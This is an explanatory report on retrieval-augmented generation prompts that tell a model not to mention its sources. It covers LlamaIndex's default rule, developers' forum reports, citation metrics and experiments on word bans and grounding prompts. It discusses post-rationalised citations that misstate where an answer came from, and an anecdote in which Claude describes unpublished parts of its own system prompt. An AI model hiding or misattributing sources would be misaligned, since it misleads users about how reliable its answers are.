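# Instructing Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Not to Mention Their Sources: Prompt Design and Its Effects on Attribution

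## What the instruction asks for and what it removes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to a question in a collection of documents and copies them into a language model's input. The model then writes its answer. Organisations use RAG when the answers are in material that the model did not see in training or that has changed since, such as a staff handbook or a shop's current terms.

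The model that writes the answer is the *generator*, and the retrieved text in its input is the *context*. Many developers instruct the generator not to mention the context, usually for reasons of tone. A customer who asks about a refund didn't supply the context and can't see it, so a reply that opens with "Based on the context provided" sounds odd. *Chat Prompts Customization*, part of the documentation for LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, contains a typical rule: "Never directly reference the given context in your answer." An instruction not to mention, cite or allude to the context is a *suppression instruction*.

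The odd-sounding words may also be the only sign of where an answer came from. An *attribution* is any link from a statement to its source, and a *citation* is an attribution that the reader can see, such as a numbered marker, a link, or a document's name. A suppression instruction removes citations but may leave other attributions in place. Some of its effects follow from definitions alone. Few experiments vary the instruction itself, so the evidence for most of its other effects comes from experiments on related prompts.

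### How the system assembles its prompt

Aalto University's *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a page from a course on working with language models, describes the steps in a retrieval-augmented system. A user submits a question, and the system searches its documents by keyword, by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or by both. It adds what it finds to the prompt, often with an instruction to answer from that material. The language model then writes a response, ideally with references. In the course's example, a user asks for a company's third-quarter revenue and the answer opens with "According to the Q3 2024 financial report", the kind of phrase that an instruction not to mention sources is meant to remove.

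The system adds the instruction when it assembles the prompt. AWS's *Build your own RAG* gives a complete template. Its system message instructs the model to use only the search results, to say so when they contain no exact answer, and to add a marker for each passage that supports the response. Its user message contains the question, followed by the retrieved passages. A suppression instruction would go in the system message, where this template has its rule about markers. In a system built this way, retrieval finishes before the prompt is assembled, so the instruction cannot change which passages the generator receives. Experiments would be needed to show whether it changes how the generator uses them.

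Assembly also determines which source details the generator can cite. If it never receives a source's date, for example, it cannot report one, even when instructed to. In FastGPT, a platform for building such assistants, a template formats each search result, with slots for the text, the source's name and a relevance score. The developer chooses which slots to use, according to FastGPT's *AI Configuration Parameters*. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends giving each passage a stable identifier and, optionally, a title, an address and a date.

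Developers often write "use only the context" and "do not mention the context" side by side, but a generator can follow one rule and break the other. The rules conflict when the context lacks the answer, because the natural reply, that the documents do not cover the question, mentions the documents. One developer, who started the OpenAI forum thread *How delete the source reference in my assistant?*, avoided this by scripting the reply, a Spanish sentence meaning "Hmm, I don't have that information".

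### Phrases, names and markers

Developers use suppression instructions to remove different things. Some object only to stock phrases. In the forum thread *Based on the information provided*, a developer describes repeatedly rewording the prompt while the bot kept producing variants of "Based on the provided text". Such a phrase indicates only that the answer came from retrieved text rather than from *parametric knowledge* (what the model learned in training and can state unaided), without identifying the text.

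Other developers want to hide the names of documents. The thread *How to instruct GPT to not link to PDFs in the Knowledge* opens with an instruction to work ideas from uploaded files into the advice "without identifying the source" and to keep linking to the developer's own websites. This developer wanted to hide particular documents rather than remove all links.

Citation markers and links are a third target. The Spanish-language assistant's prompt banned "any references or source citations", but its developer complained that a bracketed code still appeared at the end of answers. Another developer, in *Knowledge base refferences*, tried to ban both markers and file names, partly because the markers were breaking links the answers were supposed to contain.

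A prompt can forbid one of these and require another. TypingMind's *Enable LLMs to cite sources when using RAG*, a guide from a company that sells a chat interface, offers a prompt that requires a source for every response, with author, title and date where available, but bans the phrase "source from training data". This removes a clumsy expression and leaves the reader better informed. LlamaIndex's wording is much less specific. A numbered marker refers directly to the context, so a generator that follows the rule literally will drop markers and document names along with the stock phrases, even if the developer only objected to the phrases.

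### One question under three prompts

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on its website. In October 2025, a customer asks whether they can still return unworn boots they bought six weeks ago. The search finds two documents, and the shop's template passes their titles and dates to the model.

- Policy A, March 2024: customers may return unworn goods within 60 days for a full refund. The shop pays return postage.
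- Policy B, June 2025: customers may return unworn goods within 30 days for a full refund. The customer pays return postage. Customers may exchange sale goods but not return them for money. Refunds reach the original card within five working days.

The customer could return the boots under the older policy but not under the newer one. The answers below are invented examples of what each prompt is meant to produce. A real generator might answer differently.

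| Prompt | Answer | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Citing: "Cite the document behind each statement. If documents disagree, point this out." | "Sorry, no. The limit is 30 days under our June 2025 policy (B). An older policy, from March 2024, allowed 60 days (A)." | Both documents, through the links behind A and B: the two limits, the two dates, and whether the assistant picked the right one. |
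| Neutral: "Answer from the documents below." | "Sorry, no. According to our June 2025 returns policy you have 30 days, so the boots are past the limit." | One document, which the customer has to find. Its name and date are there to search for. Nothing suggests that a second policy exists. |
| Suppressing: "Answer from the documents below. Never mention, cite or allude to them." | "Sorry, no. You have 30 days to return unworn goods, so the boots are past the limit." | The arithmetic. The customer can look for a returns policy, but has no way to tell whether it is the version behind the answer. |

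All three answers are right, and the one that doesn't mention its source is the shortest and arguably the most pleasant to read. The problem arises when the generator picks the wrong policy, because "Yes, you have 60 days" reads just as smoothly. If the answer included a link to policy A, a careful customer would see the date March 2024 and question the answer. A customer who sees no link sends the boots back and learns of the mistake when the shop refuses the refund.

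When a prompt forbids mentioning sources, disagreement between documents is the hardest thing to report. OpenAI recommends instructing the generator to cite the conflicting sources and describe the disagreement, and an example prompt from Cloudflare includes an instruction to note when documents contradict each other. A strict ban on alluding to documents rules out the obvious way of doing this. The generator could still convey the substance without mentioning a document, for example by writing "the limit used to be 60 days and is now 30", but the suppressing prompt contains no instruction to do so.

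### Faithful to what?

Researchers use "faithful" and "correct" for several different properties of an answer, and a suppression instruction bears on each of them differently.

*Context faithfulness* is whether the context supports what the answer says. "You have 30 days" passes because policy B sets that limit, and "You have 90 days" fails because nothing in the context supports it. Policy A supports "You have 60 days", so a checker that looks only for a supporting passage will accept that answer too. A faithful answer can therefore be false if it repeats an outdated document. Faithfulness does not depend on citations, so a suppressed answer can be fully faithful.

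*Citation correctness* is whether the cited source supports the statement attached to it. The citation in "You have 30 days (B)" is correct, while the one in "You have 30 days (A)" is incorrect, even though the statement itself is faithful to the context.

*Citation faithfulness* is whether the generator used the cited source to produce the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define it by three conditions: the cited document must be among those retrieved, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, then finds a retrieved document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct, and the answer looks identical to one the model took from the document. They call this *post-rationalization*, and in their own test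 up to 57 percent of citations showed it.

In the shop example, the statement that refunds reach the card within five working days is the most open to post-rationalization. Many shops publish something similar, so a generator could produce the sentence without using policy B and cite B afterwards. To test for this, one could change "five" to "ten" in the generator's copy of policy B. If the answer still contains "five" and cites B, the citation does not show where the statement came from.

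Wallat and colleagues add that a model answering from its own memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out. If an assistant otherwise cites its sources, a missing citation may therefore mean that a statement came from no document. A suppression instruction removes every citation, so the reader can no longer tell whether a sentence came from policy B or from the model's parametric knowledge.

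### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise how well an answer's citations support it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them for human judges:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each benefit, both citations count toward *P*. Liu and colleagues treat every statement about the outside world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic",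 and exclude only things like questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these measures into a calculation that needs no human judge. They use a *natural language inference* model, a classifier that decides whether one text entails another. Write *φ*(*p*, *s*) = 1 if passage *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. Let *Cᵢ* be the set of passages cited for statement *sᵢ*, in an answer of *n* statements. Then:

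recall of *sᵢ* = 1 if *Cᵢ* is not empty and *φ*(all of *Cᵢ* joined together, *sᵢ*) = 1; otherwise 0

citation recall = (recall of *s₁* + … + recall of *sₙ*) ÷ *n*

For precision, a citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement on its own and the remaining citations together do. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the answer.

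Suppose that another customer asks the shop's assistant how returns work, and the citing prompt produces four statements:

1. You can return unworn goods within 30 days for a full refund (B).
2. You can exchange sale goods but not return them for money (B).
3. You pay the return postage (A).
4. The refund reaches your card within five working days.

Statements 1 and 2 each score 1 for recall. Statement 3 scores 0 because under policy A the shop pays the postage. Statement 4 scores 0 because it has no citation. Citation recall is therefore 2/4, or 50 percent. Two of the three citations support their statements, so citation precision is 2/3, or 67 percent. If the generator had also cited policy A for statement 2, recall would be the same, but precision would drop to 2/4, since policy A contains nothing about sale goods.

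Policy B supports all four statements, so the answer is completely faithful to its context. If the three markers are removed and every other word is kept, the answer is still completely faithful, but citation recall is 0/4 because each *Cᵢ* is empty, and precision is undefined because there are no citations to average. The zero follows from the formula and is not evidence of how well the generator read its documents. Liu and colleagues left ChatGPT and Google's Bard out of their 2023 evaluation because neither gave in-line citations at the time, so both "trivially have low verifiability".

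The measures can also mislead in the other direction. The statement "You have 60 days (A)" scores 100 percent on recall and precision, but the customer would still lose a refund. An answer that names "our June 2025 returns policy" in its prose helps the reader but would score zero under a procedure that counts only markers. A friendly "I'm happy to help" lowers recall in Gao and colleagues' version, which counts every sentence as a statement, while Liu and colleagues would have their judges ignore it.

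The formulas also depend on the judge behind *φ*. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of whether cited evidence supported a generated sentence. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of supported from unsupported sentences and 0.5 means chance, one inference model scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. A checker built for the purpose scored 0.85 on the same long answers. The study did not test the classifier that Gao and colleagues used, so the result is a general warning that a recall figure from an automatic judge needs to be checked against human labels on the same kind of answer.

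### What the operator can still see

*Traceability* is whether someone can find out which source a statement came from. An answer that doesn't mention its sources gives the customer no way to trace it, but the shop, which operates the system, may still have a record of what the search returned. FastGPT has a button that displays the full context sent to the model. In Dify, another platform for building assistants, the search results are a variable separate from the answer, and a reply in the forum thread *Why Citation and Attribution toggle does not appear in my Add Feature* explains how a developer can pass that variable to a later step and read its contents. TypingMind has a setting that shows users links to the source documents, so an operator can provide both a natural-sounding answer and a visible list of sources.

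How an operator removes citations affects how much of the record survives. OpenAI's guide includes code that extracts the markers from a finished answer and can delete them before the user sees it, and developers who replied to the Spanish-language assistant's owner were already removing markers in a similar way. An operator who saves the answer before deleting the markers keeps a link from each cited statement to a passage, but one who forbids the markers in the prompt has, at best, the retrieval log. In the boots case, that log lists policies A and B without recording which of them produced the answer.

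The shop could trace a figure such as 60 days to its source, since only policy A contains that number. But if both documents support a statement, or the generator could have written it from parametric knowledge, the shop cannot tell from the log where the statement came from. The shop could search for a matching passage afterward, which is called *post-hoc attribution*. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added this way as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model produced the answer. A match would show that a policy supports the statement, but not whether the generator used it.

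## What published prompts and developers' reports show

LlamaIndex's default prompt includes an instruction not to reference the context, and the toolkit sends this prompt with every question unless the developer replaces it. A published prompt is direct evidence of what its designers want from a model, but not of how many systems use it or how the rule affects answers. The closest evidence on effects comes from developers' reports of trying such rules and from a few experiments in which researchers forbade a model to use certain words.

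### LlamaIndex's default prompt

When the generator is a chat model, LlamaIndex sends it two messages. The system message describes the generator as an expert question-answering system and tells it to answer from the context "and not prior knowledge". It then lists two rules. The first bans directly referencing the context. The second tells the model to avoid the phrases "Based on the context" and "The context information", or "anything along those lines". The user message contains the retrieved text under the heading "Context information is below", then a reminder to ignore prior knowledge, then the question.

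Rule 2 alone would only govern tone, but Rule 1 makes the prompt a full suppression instruction. The prompt has no exception for answers that need to mention a document. The generator must "always answer", but the prompt has no guidance for questions that the context doesn't answer.

In LlamaIndex's own demonstration, the only document is an essay by the investor Paul Graham, and the question is "Who is Joe Biden?" Under the default prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini replied, "The provided information does not contain any details about Joe Biden." The model stuck to the context but broke rule 2, because "The provided information" is very close to the two phrases the rule tells it to avoid. This directly shows a suppression instruction failing, though on only one question.

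The ban doesn't apply to all of the toolkit's answers. LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* includes a version of the prompt for completion models, which continue a text instead of replying to messages. That version also tells the model to answer only from the context, but it doesn't include the ban. In *how come the accumulate response*, a thread on LlamaIndex's community forum, a developer noticed that one of the toolkit's modes for composing answers also lacked the system message, and thought this mattered because the message contained rule 1. Two applications built on the same toolkit can therefore differ in whether they suppress sources, even if neither developer chose this.

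### When the rule appeared, and why

LlamaIndex probably added the rule in August 2023. Its release notes don't mention the rule, so this date is inferred from the timing of changes to the default prompts. According to the notes, version 0.7.24, of 10 August, replaced the default model, text-davinci-003, with gpt-3.5-turbo and changed several prompts "to work better with gpt-3.5-turbo". The developers reversed the new defaults on 11 August, then restored them the same day in version 0.8.0. Version 0.8.2, of 14 August, made a "small tweak" to the default prompts. According to a reply in the forum thread *Hi Logan M I haven t upgraded llama*, the default templates for answering questions and refining answers changed in version 0.8.0.

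The notes don't give a reason for the rule either, and LlamaIndex (2023) mentioned only "enhanced prompts" in the September newsletter announcing the new defaults. Older forum threads point to a practical problem. When the retrieved text is too long for one input, LlamaIndex sends the first part, gets an answer, and then sends that answer back with the next part, asking the model to improve or repeat it. In *Gpt 3.5*, a developer asked about a company's annual report and got a reply that opened with "The existing answer is still relevant", although the user had never seen an existing answer. The older text-davinci-003 didn't do this.

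The failure in *Prompt stuff* was worse, because the model output only a comment that the original answer was "still accurate and complete", without the answer itself. Banning discussion of the earlier answer would improve more than the tone here, because the user needs the answer. A reply in *Gpt 3.5* offered a draft prompt with the line "Never reference the new context or my previous query directly". The draft calls a function that LlamaIndex removed on 24 August 2023, so it probably predates the default rule and may be the source of that rule's wording.

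In *Hi folks, I'm following the starter*, a developer who wanted citations later asked about the rule's purpose, because the default prompt seemed to forbid them. Someone replied that the rule was meant to stop phrases like "From the provided context", not to prevent citations. The developer could still get the sources from a separate field of the response object. This is an informal forum answer, but it fits the earlier threads. If it is right, LlamaIndex wanted what rule 2 describes, and rule 1 goes further than intended.

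*Hi Logan M I haven t upgraded llama* describes a drop in accuracy after the new prompts arrived. A developer who had been getting about 10 "yes" answers to a set of questions now got 50, of which 40 were wrong, and blamed the new prompts. LlamaIndex had changed several templates at once, so it's unclear from the report whether the ban contributed.

### What developers tried

The threads on OpenAI's forum mostly record failures, partly because a developer whose first attempt works has no reason to ask for help. The threads are direct evidence of how suppression instructions can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

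The developers also wanted different things. The developer in *Based on the provided context* wanted answers to sound "as natural as possible". The one in *Based on the information provided* wanted the bot to answer "like it is speaking as the authority". This is a bigger request, because a bot can sound natural while making it clear that it is relaying a document, but one that speaks as the authority gives a customer no hint that its answer is only as reliable as the documents it found.

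The second developer's model seems to have picked up whatever name the prompt gave the source material. The system message described an assistant "answering questions based on the context provided", almost the same phrase the developer was trying to remove. When the developer deleted every mention of "context", the bot wrote "based on the information provided" instead. The developer then labelled each passage as guidance from the community, and the bot began referring to "the guidance provided". Adding sample questions and answers in the preferred style didn't help. The developer was also requesting one kind of attribution while trying to remove another, since the prompt included an instruction to specify the speaker of each section where possible.

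Models sometimes told users about the instruction not to mention their sources. In *Why the model keeps referring to the "provided documents" in reply*, a developer reported telling the model not to use the internal document as a reference in its output. Asked about India's constitution, the model began by saying it would answer from the knowledge base "without revealing that I am using it", then cited "the document you provided", although the user had provided nothing. *Anthropic default prompt in llamaindex* reports a similar reply from Anthropic's Claude 2, used with LlamaIndex. Asked how to build a career in AI, it opened with "Unfortunately I cannot directly reference the given context in my answer" and apologised again at the end. Such replies are awkward, but they do at least show the user that there is a hidden source.

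The model may also receive instructions that the developer didn't write. Another participant in the "provided documents" thread blamed OpenAI's file-search tool, saying that it inserts its own instruction just before the user's message and presents the developer's files as the user's. That would explain why the model refers to "the document you provided". It would also mean that developers were working against an instruction they couldn't edit, so the participant recommended running the search separately and writing one's own instructions. The thread doesn't include the inserted text. A third developer had tried many system prompts without success, while a fourth said that careful prompting had solved the problem but didn't share the wording.

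*Changing prompts to remove references to context* has the most specific fixes. The developer's prompt told the model to reply only "Don't know" when the context lacked an answer. The model instead wrote that "the context does not provide information about the reason for eclipses". When it did find an answer, it sometimes added "mentioned in the context". One participant suggested first asking the model whether the material is sufficient, allowing only "Yes", "No" or "Difficult to decide", and then requesting the answer in a second step. Another suggested a reply with two labelled fields, one for whether the data contains the answer and one for the answer without comment, and estimated that this should work "perfectly" with GPT-4 and 90 percent of the time with GPT-3.5. A third found it enough to ask the model not to mention the term "context" or add explanations.

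With a two-field reply, the application can check the first field and, if the answer is missing, display a message that the developer wrote in advance. The generator then doesn't have to explain the gap while avoiding any mention of its sources. This only works for missing answers, because a yes-or-no field can't describe a conflict between two documents.

### How well models obey a ban

Researchers have tested bans on particular words more carefully than bans on mentioning sources. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played a version of the party game Taboo, describing a target word without using a list of forbidden ones. Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0 percent of cases when the prompt did not ban them and in 91.2 percent when it did. With the ban and reasoning on, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b avoided them in 97.4 percent. A plain instruction therefore works most of the time,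 even on small models.

The same study tested mechanically blocking the forbidden words while the model wrote. Gemma did better with blocking than with the instruction, at 98.5 and 96.4 percent in two versions, but gpt-oss-20b did worse, at 92.3 and 87.1 percent. In almost all the remaining failures, the model used the target word itself. A developer who blocks the word "context" might have a similar problem, since the model used "information" instead when the forum developer removed "context" from the prompt.

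These figures apply only indirectly to suppression instructions. A Taboo player gets a fixed list of forbidden words, whereas "anything along those lines" doesn't specify which phrases count. But a Taboo description often needs the forbidden words, while an answer about boots doesn't need the phrase "based on the context", so a modern model may well drop a stock opening more reliably than it plays Taboo.

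Part of the difficulty is that a ban has to mention what it forbids. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines this with 2,500 prompts that each call for a single word, such as one that asks for the capital of France but forbids "Paris". To work, the ban must lower the probability of "Paris" enough for the model to give another answer. Bans that failed lowered the probability of the forbidden word much less than those that succeeded, or not at all, and sometimes raised it.

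The model paid more attention to the forbidden word, "Paris", than to the negation, "do not", in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes, so that pattern doesn't distinguish the two. Based on the results, *Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests that instructions which avoid naming the word could work better, but the experiment didn't establish this.

The text between the ban and the answer may also matter. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told models not to mention a concept, inserted other text, and measured how strongly the concept came back. The rebound appeared immediately after the instruction and grew when the inserted text was longer or related in meaning, while repetition helped the models suppress the concept. In LlamaIndex's prompt, the ban comes first and the retrieved text follows, often at length, under a heading that contains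 the word "context". The experiment didn't involve retrieval, but if the finding carries over, a developer might do better to put the rule after the retrieved text, close to the question.

There is also evidence against the stronger claim that forbidding a phrase is worse than mentioning it without a ban. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal state. The concept was easiest to recover after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and much harder if it had never appeared. Some individual components responded more strongly to the ban than to the mention, but the model as a whole did not. LlamaIndex's user message mentions "context information" twice, so deleting only the ban would be unlikely to help. Renaming the material throughout might help, although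 the forum developer's experience with "guidance" suggests that the new name would appear in answers instead.

### Three warnings that need to mention a document

A generator can drop "based on the context" from a good answer without changing the rest of the sentence, but it cannot warn the user about the documents without mentioning them. Contextual AI, which sells RAG systems, cautions in its documentation that it cannot guarantee full adherence when instructions conflict. "Use only the context" conflicts with "never mention it" in at least three situations.

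The invented replies below illustrate them, using the shop from the earlier example. Those in the right-hand column are examples of what a generator that obeys the ban might produce.

| Situation | The warning in its natural wording | What may be left under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks about delivery to Norway, and the search finds only returns policies. | "I could only find our returns policies, and they don't cover delivery to Norway." | "We don't deliver to Norway." |
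| An undated web page and an undated leaflet disagree about who pays return postage. | "According to our website we pay the postage, but according to the leaflet in the box you do. Please check with us before sending anything." | "Return postage is free." |
| In October 2025, the search finds the March 2024 policy but misses the newer one. | "The latest policy I can find is from March 2024. It allows 60 days, but that may have changed." | "You have 60 days." |

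The Norway reply presents a gap in the documents as a fact about the shop. A scripted reply like the Spanish-language assistant's avoids this, and leaves out only that the assistant had nothing but returns policies to work from. The LlamaIndex default prompt has no scripted reply. The prompt in *Based on the information provided* has a poor one, because when the context is no help the bot is supposed to reply "Could you rephrase your question and be more specific?" A customer who had asked a clear question about Norway would then keep rewording it without getting an answer.

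A disagreement between documents is harder to express without mentioning them. In the boots example, the generator could present the two limits as an old rule and a new one only because each policy had a date. If neither document had a date, the two would simply contradict each other. The generator could write "it isn't clear who pays the postage", which would be much better than picking a side. But the customer couldn't then mention the leaflet to the shop's staff, and the staff wouldn't learn which document needs correcting.

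LlamaIndex's step-by-step refining may make this worse. Suppose the website's text arrives in the first batch and the leaflet in the second. The refining prompt allows the generator only to rewrite the original answer or repeat it, and instructs it to repeat the answer "when in doubt". The prompt also forbids any reference to the original answer or the context, so the generator isn't allowed to report that the new text contradicts the old. Which version the customer gets could then depend on which document the search ranked higher. This is inferred from the prompt's wording, and a test might show that models don't follow it.

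Out-of-date sources are the easiest to miss, because nothing in the context looks wrong. The generator can attach the date to the fact instead of the document, as in "As of March 2024, the limit was 60 days." A strict reader might still call that an allusion to a source, but it would probably pass in most cases. The ban does stop the generator from habitually naming a dated policy, which would have supplied the date without a separate instruction. LlamaIndex's demonstration shows how an undated statement ages. After the developers replaced the default prompt with one that told the model to answer regardless, the reply began "Joe Biden is the 46th President of the United States", which stopped being true in January 2025. The replacement prompt contains no ban, so suppression didn't cause the omission, but the reader, like the customer who reads "You have 60 days", can't tell how old the information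 is.

The wording of the instructions shows that they conflict, but none of these sources measured how often a ban causes a generator to drop a warning. When GPT-4o mini broke LlamaIndex's rule, the reader benefited. A model that follows instructions more strictly could do worse in this case.

### A narrower instruction

A developer who only objects to stock phrases can ask for less. The following wording is an illustration, and it would need testing on the model that is going to use it:

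> Answer the customer's question using only the passages below. Begin with the answer. The customer cannot see the passages, so leave out stock phrases about using them. Name a document, by a title and date the customer would recognise, whenever this helps the customer judge the answer. If the passages do not answer the question, explain what you could not find and which documents you checked. Do not guess. If passages disagree, give both versions and name the document behind each. If the newest relevant passage is more than a year old, give its date and suggest confirming the answer with the shop.

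The first paragraph bans the phrases without quoting any of them, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests, and tells the generator to begin with the answer instead. The word "passages" could still appear in replies, as "guidance" did for the forum developer. If it does, the simplest remedy may be a few lines of code that delete a stock opening before the customer sees it.

The age limit is there because "out of date" is too vague for a generator to apply. To apply the limit, the generator needs today's date and the date of each passage, and the application has to supply both. The one-year limit is arbitrary and would suit a returns policy better than a train timetable. It also won't catch a policy that is less than a year old but that the shop has already replaced.

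To test the wording, a developer could collect some questions that the documents don't answer, some that they answer in conflicting ways, and some for which the only source is old. Running each set under both the strict ban and the narrower instruction would show how many warnings each prompt produces. The test should also include ordinary questions, since a prompt that emphasizes warnings might produce unnecessary ones.

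### Amazon's prompt for citations

The AWS template for Amazon's Nova models restricts answers to the context, as LlamaIndex's does, but requires citation markers. A prompt can therefore restrict a model to its context without making it hide that context.

AWS says the markers let users go back to the cited passages and assess whether the answer is faithful to them, but it offers no evidence that users do this. The template also handles missing answers better than LlamaIndex's default. If the search results are completely irrelevant, the generator should say that it found no exact answer and summarise the results. A customer asking about Norway would learn that the search had found only returns policies.

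However, the template doesn't mention disagreement between sources or their age. A generator could follow every instruction in it, write "You have 60 days" with a citation marker for the old policy, and leave the customer to notice the date. Requiring citations allows the generator to word a warning about the source, but the developer still has to ask for one. AWS's prompt is advice that a developer has to copy into an application, whereas LlamaIndex's is included by default.

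### The unpublished parts of Claude's prompt

Prompts from toolkits are easy to inspect because developers need to edit them. Prompts in finished consumer products are harder to inspect. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, and the programmer Simon Willison keeps a record of how they change. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that, in September 2026, the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets the model end an abusive conversation, but the model could describe detailed rules for using it.

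Willison asked the model where the rules came from. According to its answer, further blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on, and the published page doesn't include them. The answer listed notes on the memory system, tools for searching past chats, and guidelines for web search and citations. Willison concluded that "crucial portions of the system prompt" remain unpublished.

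This comes from the model's own account of its instructions, which may be wrong. The detailed rules for the missing tool make the account more believable, although the model could have learned such rules in training or made them up. Even if the list is accurate, it shows only that Claude has citation guidelines. The published prompt doesn't show when, if ever, those guidelines require or forbid citations.

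## Experiments on naming the source in the prompt

Developers add a suppression instruction to change how answers are worded, but a model told not to write "according to our returns policy" might also rely less on the policy and more on its parametric knowledge. Searches of research preprints found no experiment that adds or removes a suppression instruction while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The evidence here is therefore indirect and comes from experiments that named a source in the prompt, or told the model how far to rely on one, and measured how the answers changed.

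### "According to Wikipedia"

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tested whether adding a sentence such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions would make language models repeat more of Wikipedia. The researchers retrieved no documents, but the models had presumably seen Wikipedia in training.

To measure this, they devised the QUIP-Score, short for "Quoted Information Precision". For an answer *Y* and a body of text *C*:

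QUIP(*Y*; *C*) = 25-character sequences in *Y* that also occur in *C* ÷ all 25-character sequences in *Y*

Twenty-five characters is about five words. An answer of 124 characters contains 100 overlapping sequences of that length, so if 37 of them occur in Wikipedia, the score is 37 percent. To make the lookup fast, the researchers stored Wikipedia in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records only whether a string is present. Matches must be exact, so a paraphrase counts as a miss. Whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9 percent, and documents from a general training collection scored 17 percent. In a hand-checked sample, 20 percent of the answers that scored below 25 percent contained invented claims, compared with 6 percent of the answers that scored above 75 percent.

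The table gives some of ChatGPT's results on three question sets: Natural Questions, which come from real web searches; HotpotQA, which requires combining facts; and ELI5, which asks for long explanations. For the first two, the model wrote a short answer and an explanation, and the score covers the explanation.

| Text added after the question | Natural Questions: QUIP | Natural Questions: correct answers | HotpotQA: QUIP | ELI5: QUIP |
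|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 26.5 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 33.9 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
| An instruction to use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| An instruction to use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| An instruction not to use any information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

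The best prompt raised quoting on Natural Questions by about an eighth and accuracy by one point. But a prompt worded as a promise to quote Wikipedia directly raised the QUIP-Score only slightly and cut correct answers from 32.9 to 27.6 percent. Five other models, including GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, quoted between 5 and 105 percent more with the best prompt than without it, while the smallest models tested gained nothing. The method also worked with sources other than Wikipedia. On US tax questions, naming the tax code raised ChatGPT's QUIP-Score from 4.4 to 13.3 percent and its accuracy from 52 to 55 percent.

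Weller and colleagues call the prompts in the last three rows anti-grounding prompts. They say these prompts score the same as or worse than no added text, which fits the table apart from two slightly higher scores on ELI5. Naming a rival source had much more effect than forbidding Wikipedia, which never lowered quoting by as much as two points. The ban on Wikipedia is the closest thing in the study to a suppression instruction, but it forbids using a source rather than mentioning it.

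The study printed five sample answers written under the grounding prompt, and none mentions Wikipedia. When asked why a toothbrush makes people gag but food doesn't, ChatGPT wrote something closer to an encyclopedia entry. So a source's name in the prompt can change what a model writes even if the name never appears in the answer.

### Turning a passage into someone's opinion

The models in that study answered from memory, so its results concern parametric knowledge rather than context faithfulness. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage to read, as a RAG system does. They reasoned that people can answer a factual question from memory but have to check what someone said before reporting that person's opinion. Their opinion-based prompt therefore presents the passage as a statement by a narrator called Bob.

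Take the earlier suggestion of changing "five" to "ten" in the generator's copy of the shop's policy. An ordinary prompt would read:

> Refunds reach the original card within ten working days. How long do refunds take?

The opinion-based version, leaving out the labels that mark the question and answer, is:

> Bob said, "Refunds reach the original card within ten working days." How long do refunds take in Bob's opinion?

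A model that has learned from other shops' websites that refunds take five days could answer "five" to the first prompt. The second prompt is about Bob's view, which only the passage contains. "Ten working days" is a complete answer to either prompt, so the model doesn't have to mention Bob.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary prompt and two other variants. The *attributed* prompt adds "based on the given text" to the question, which is almost the same phrase developers try to keep out of answers. The *instruction-based* prompt begins with an instruction to read the passage.

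Their knowledge-conflict test started from questions that a model could already answer from memory. They replaced the answer in each passage with another name or value of the same kind, then measured how often the model stuck to its memorised answer:

memorisation ratio = *pₒ* ÷ (*pₒ* + *pₛ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of replies containing the original answer, and *pₛ* is the share containing the substitute. In one altered passage, a performer called Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show instead of Lady Gaga. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Lady Gaga" under the ordinary, attributed and instruction-based prompts, but answered "Bosco" under the opinion-based one.

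A second test used 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, including 50 that the supplied documents didn't answer. For those 50, the right choice was "I don't know".

| Prompt | Memorisation ratio, text-davinci-003 | Memorisation ratio, Llama 2 7B | Correct "I don't know", text-davinci-003 | Correct "I don't know", Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2% | 44.6% | 30.6% | 14.3% |
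| Attributed | 16.6% | 26.4% | 65.3% | 16.3% |
| Instruction-based | 17.7% | 20.2% | 81.6% | 26.5% |
| Opinion-based | 11.0% | 16.4% | 83.3% | 30.6% |
| Opinion plus instruction | 9.1% | 15.1% | 87.8% | 36.7% |

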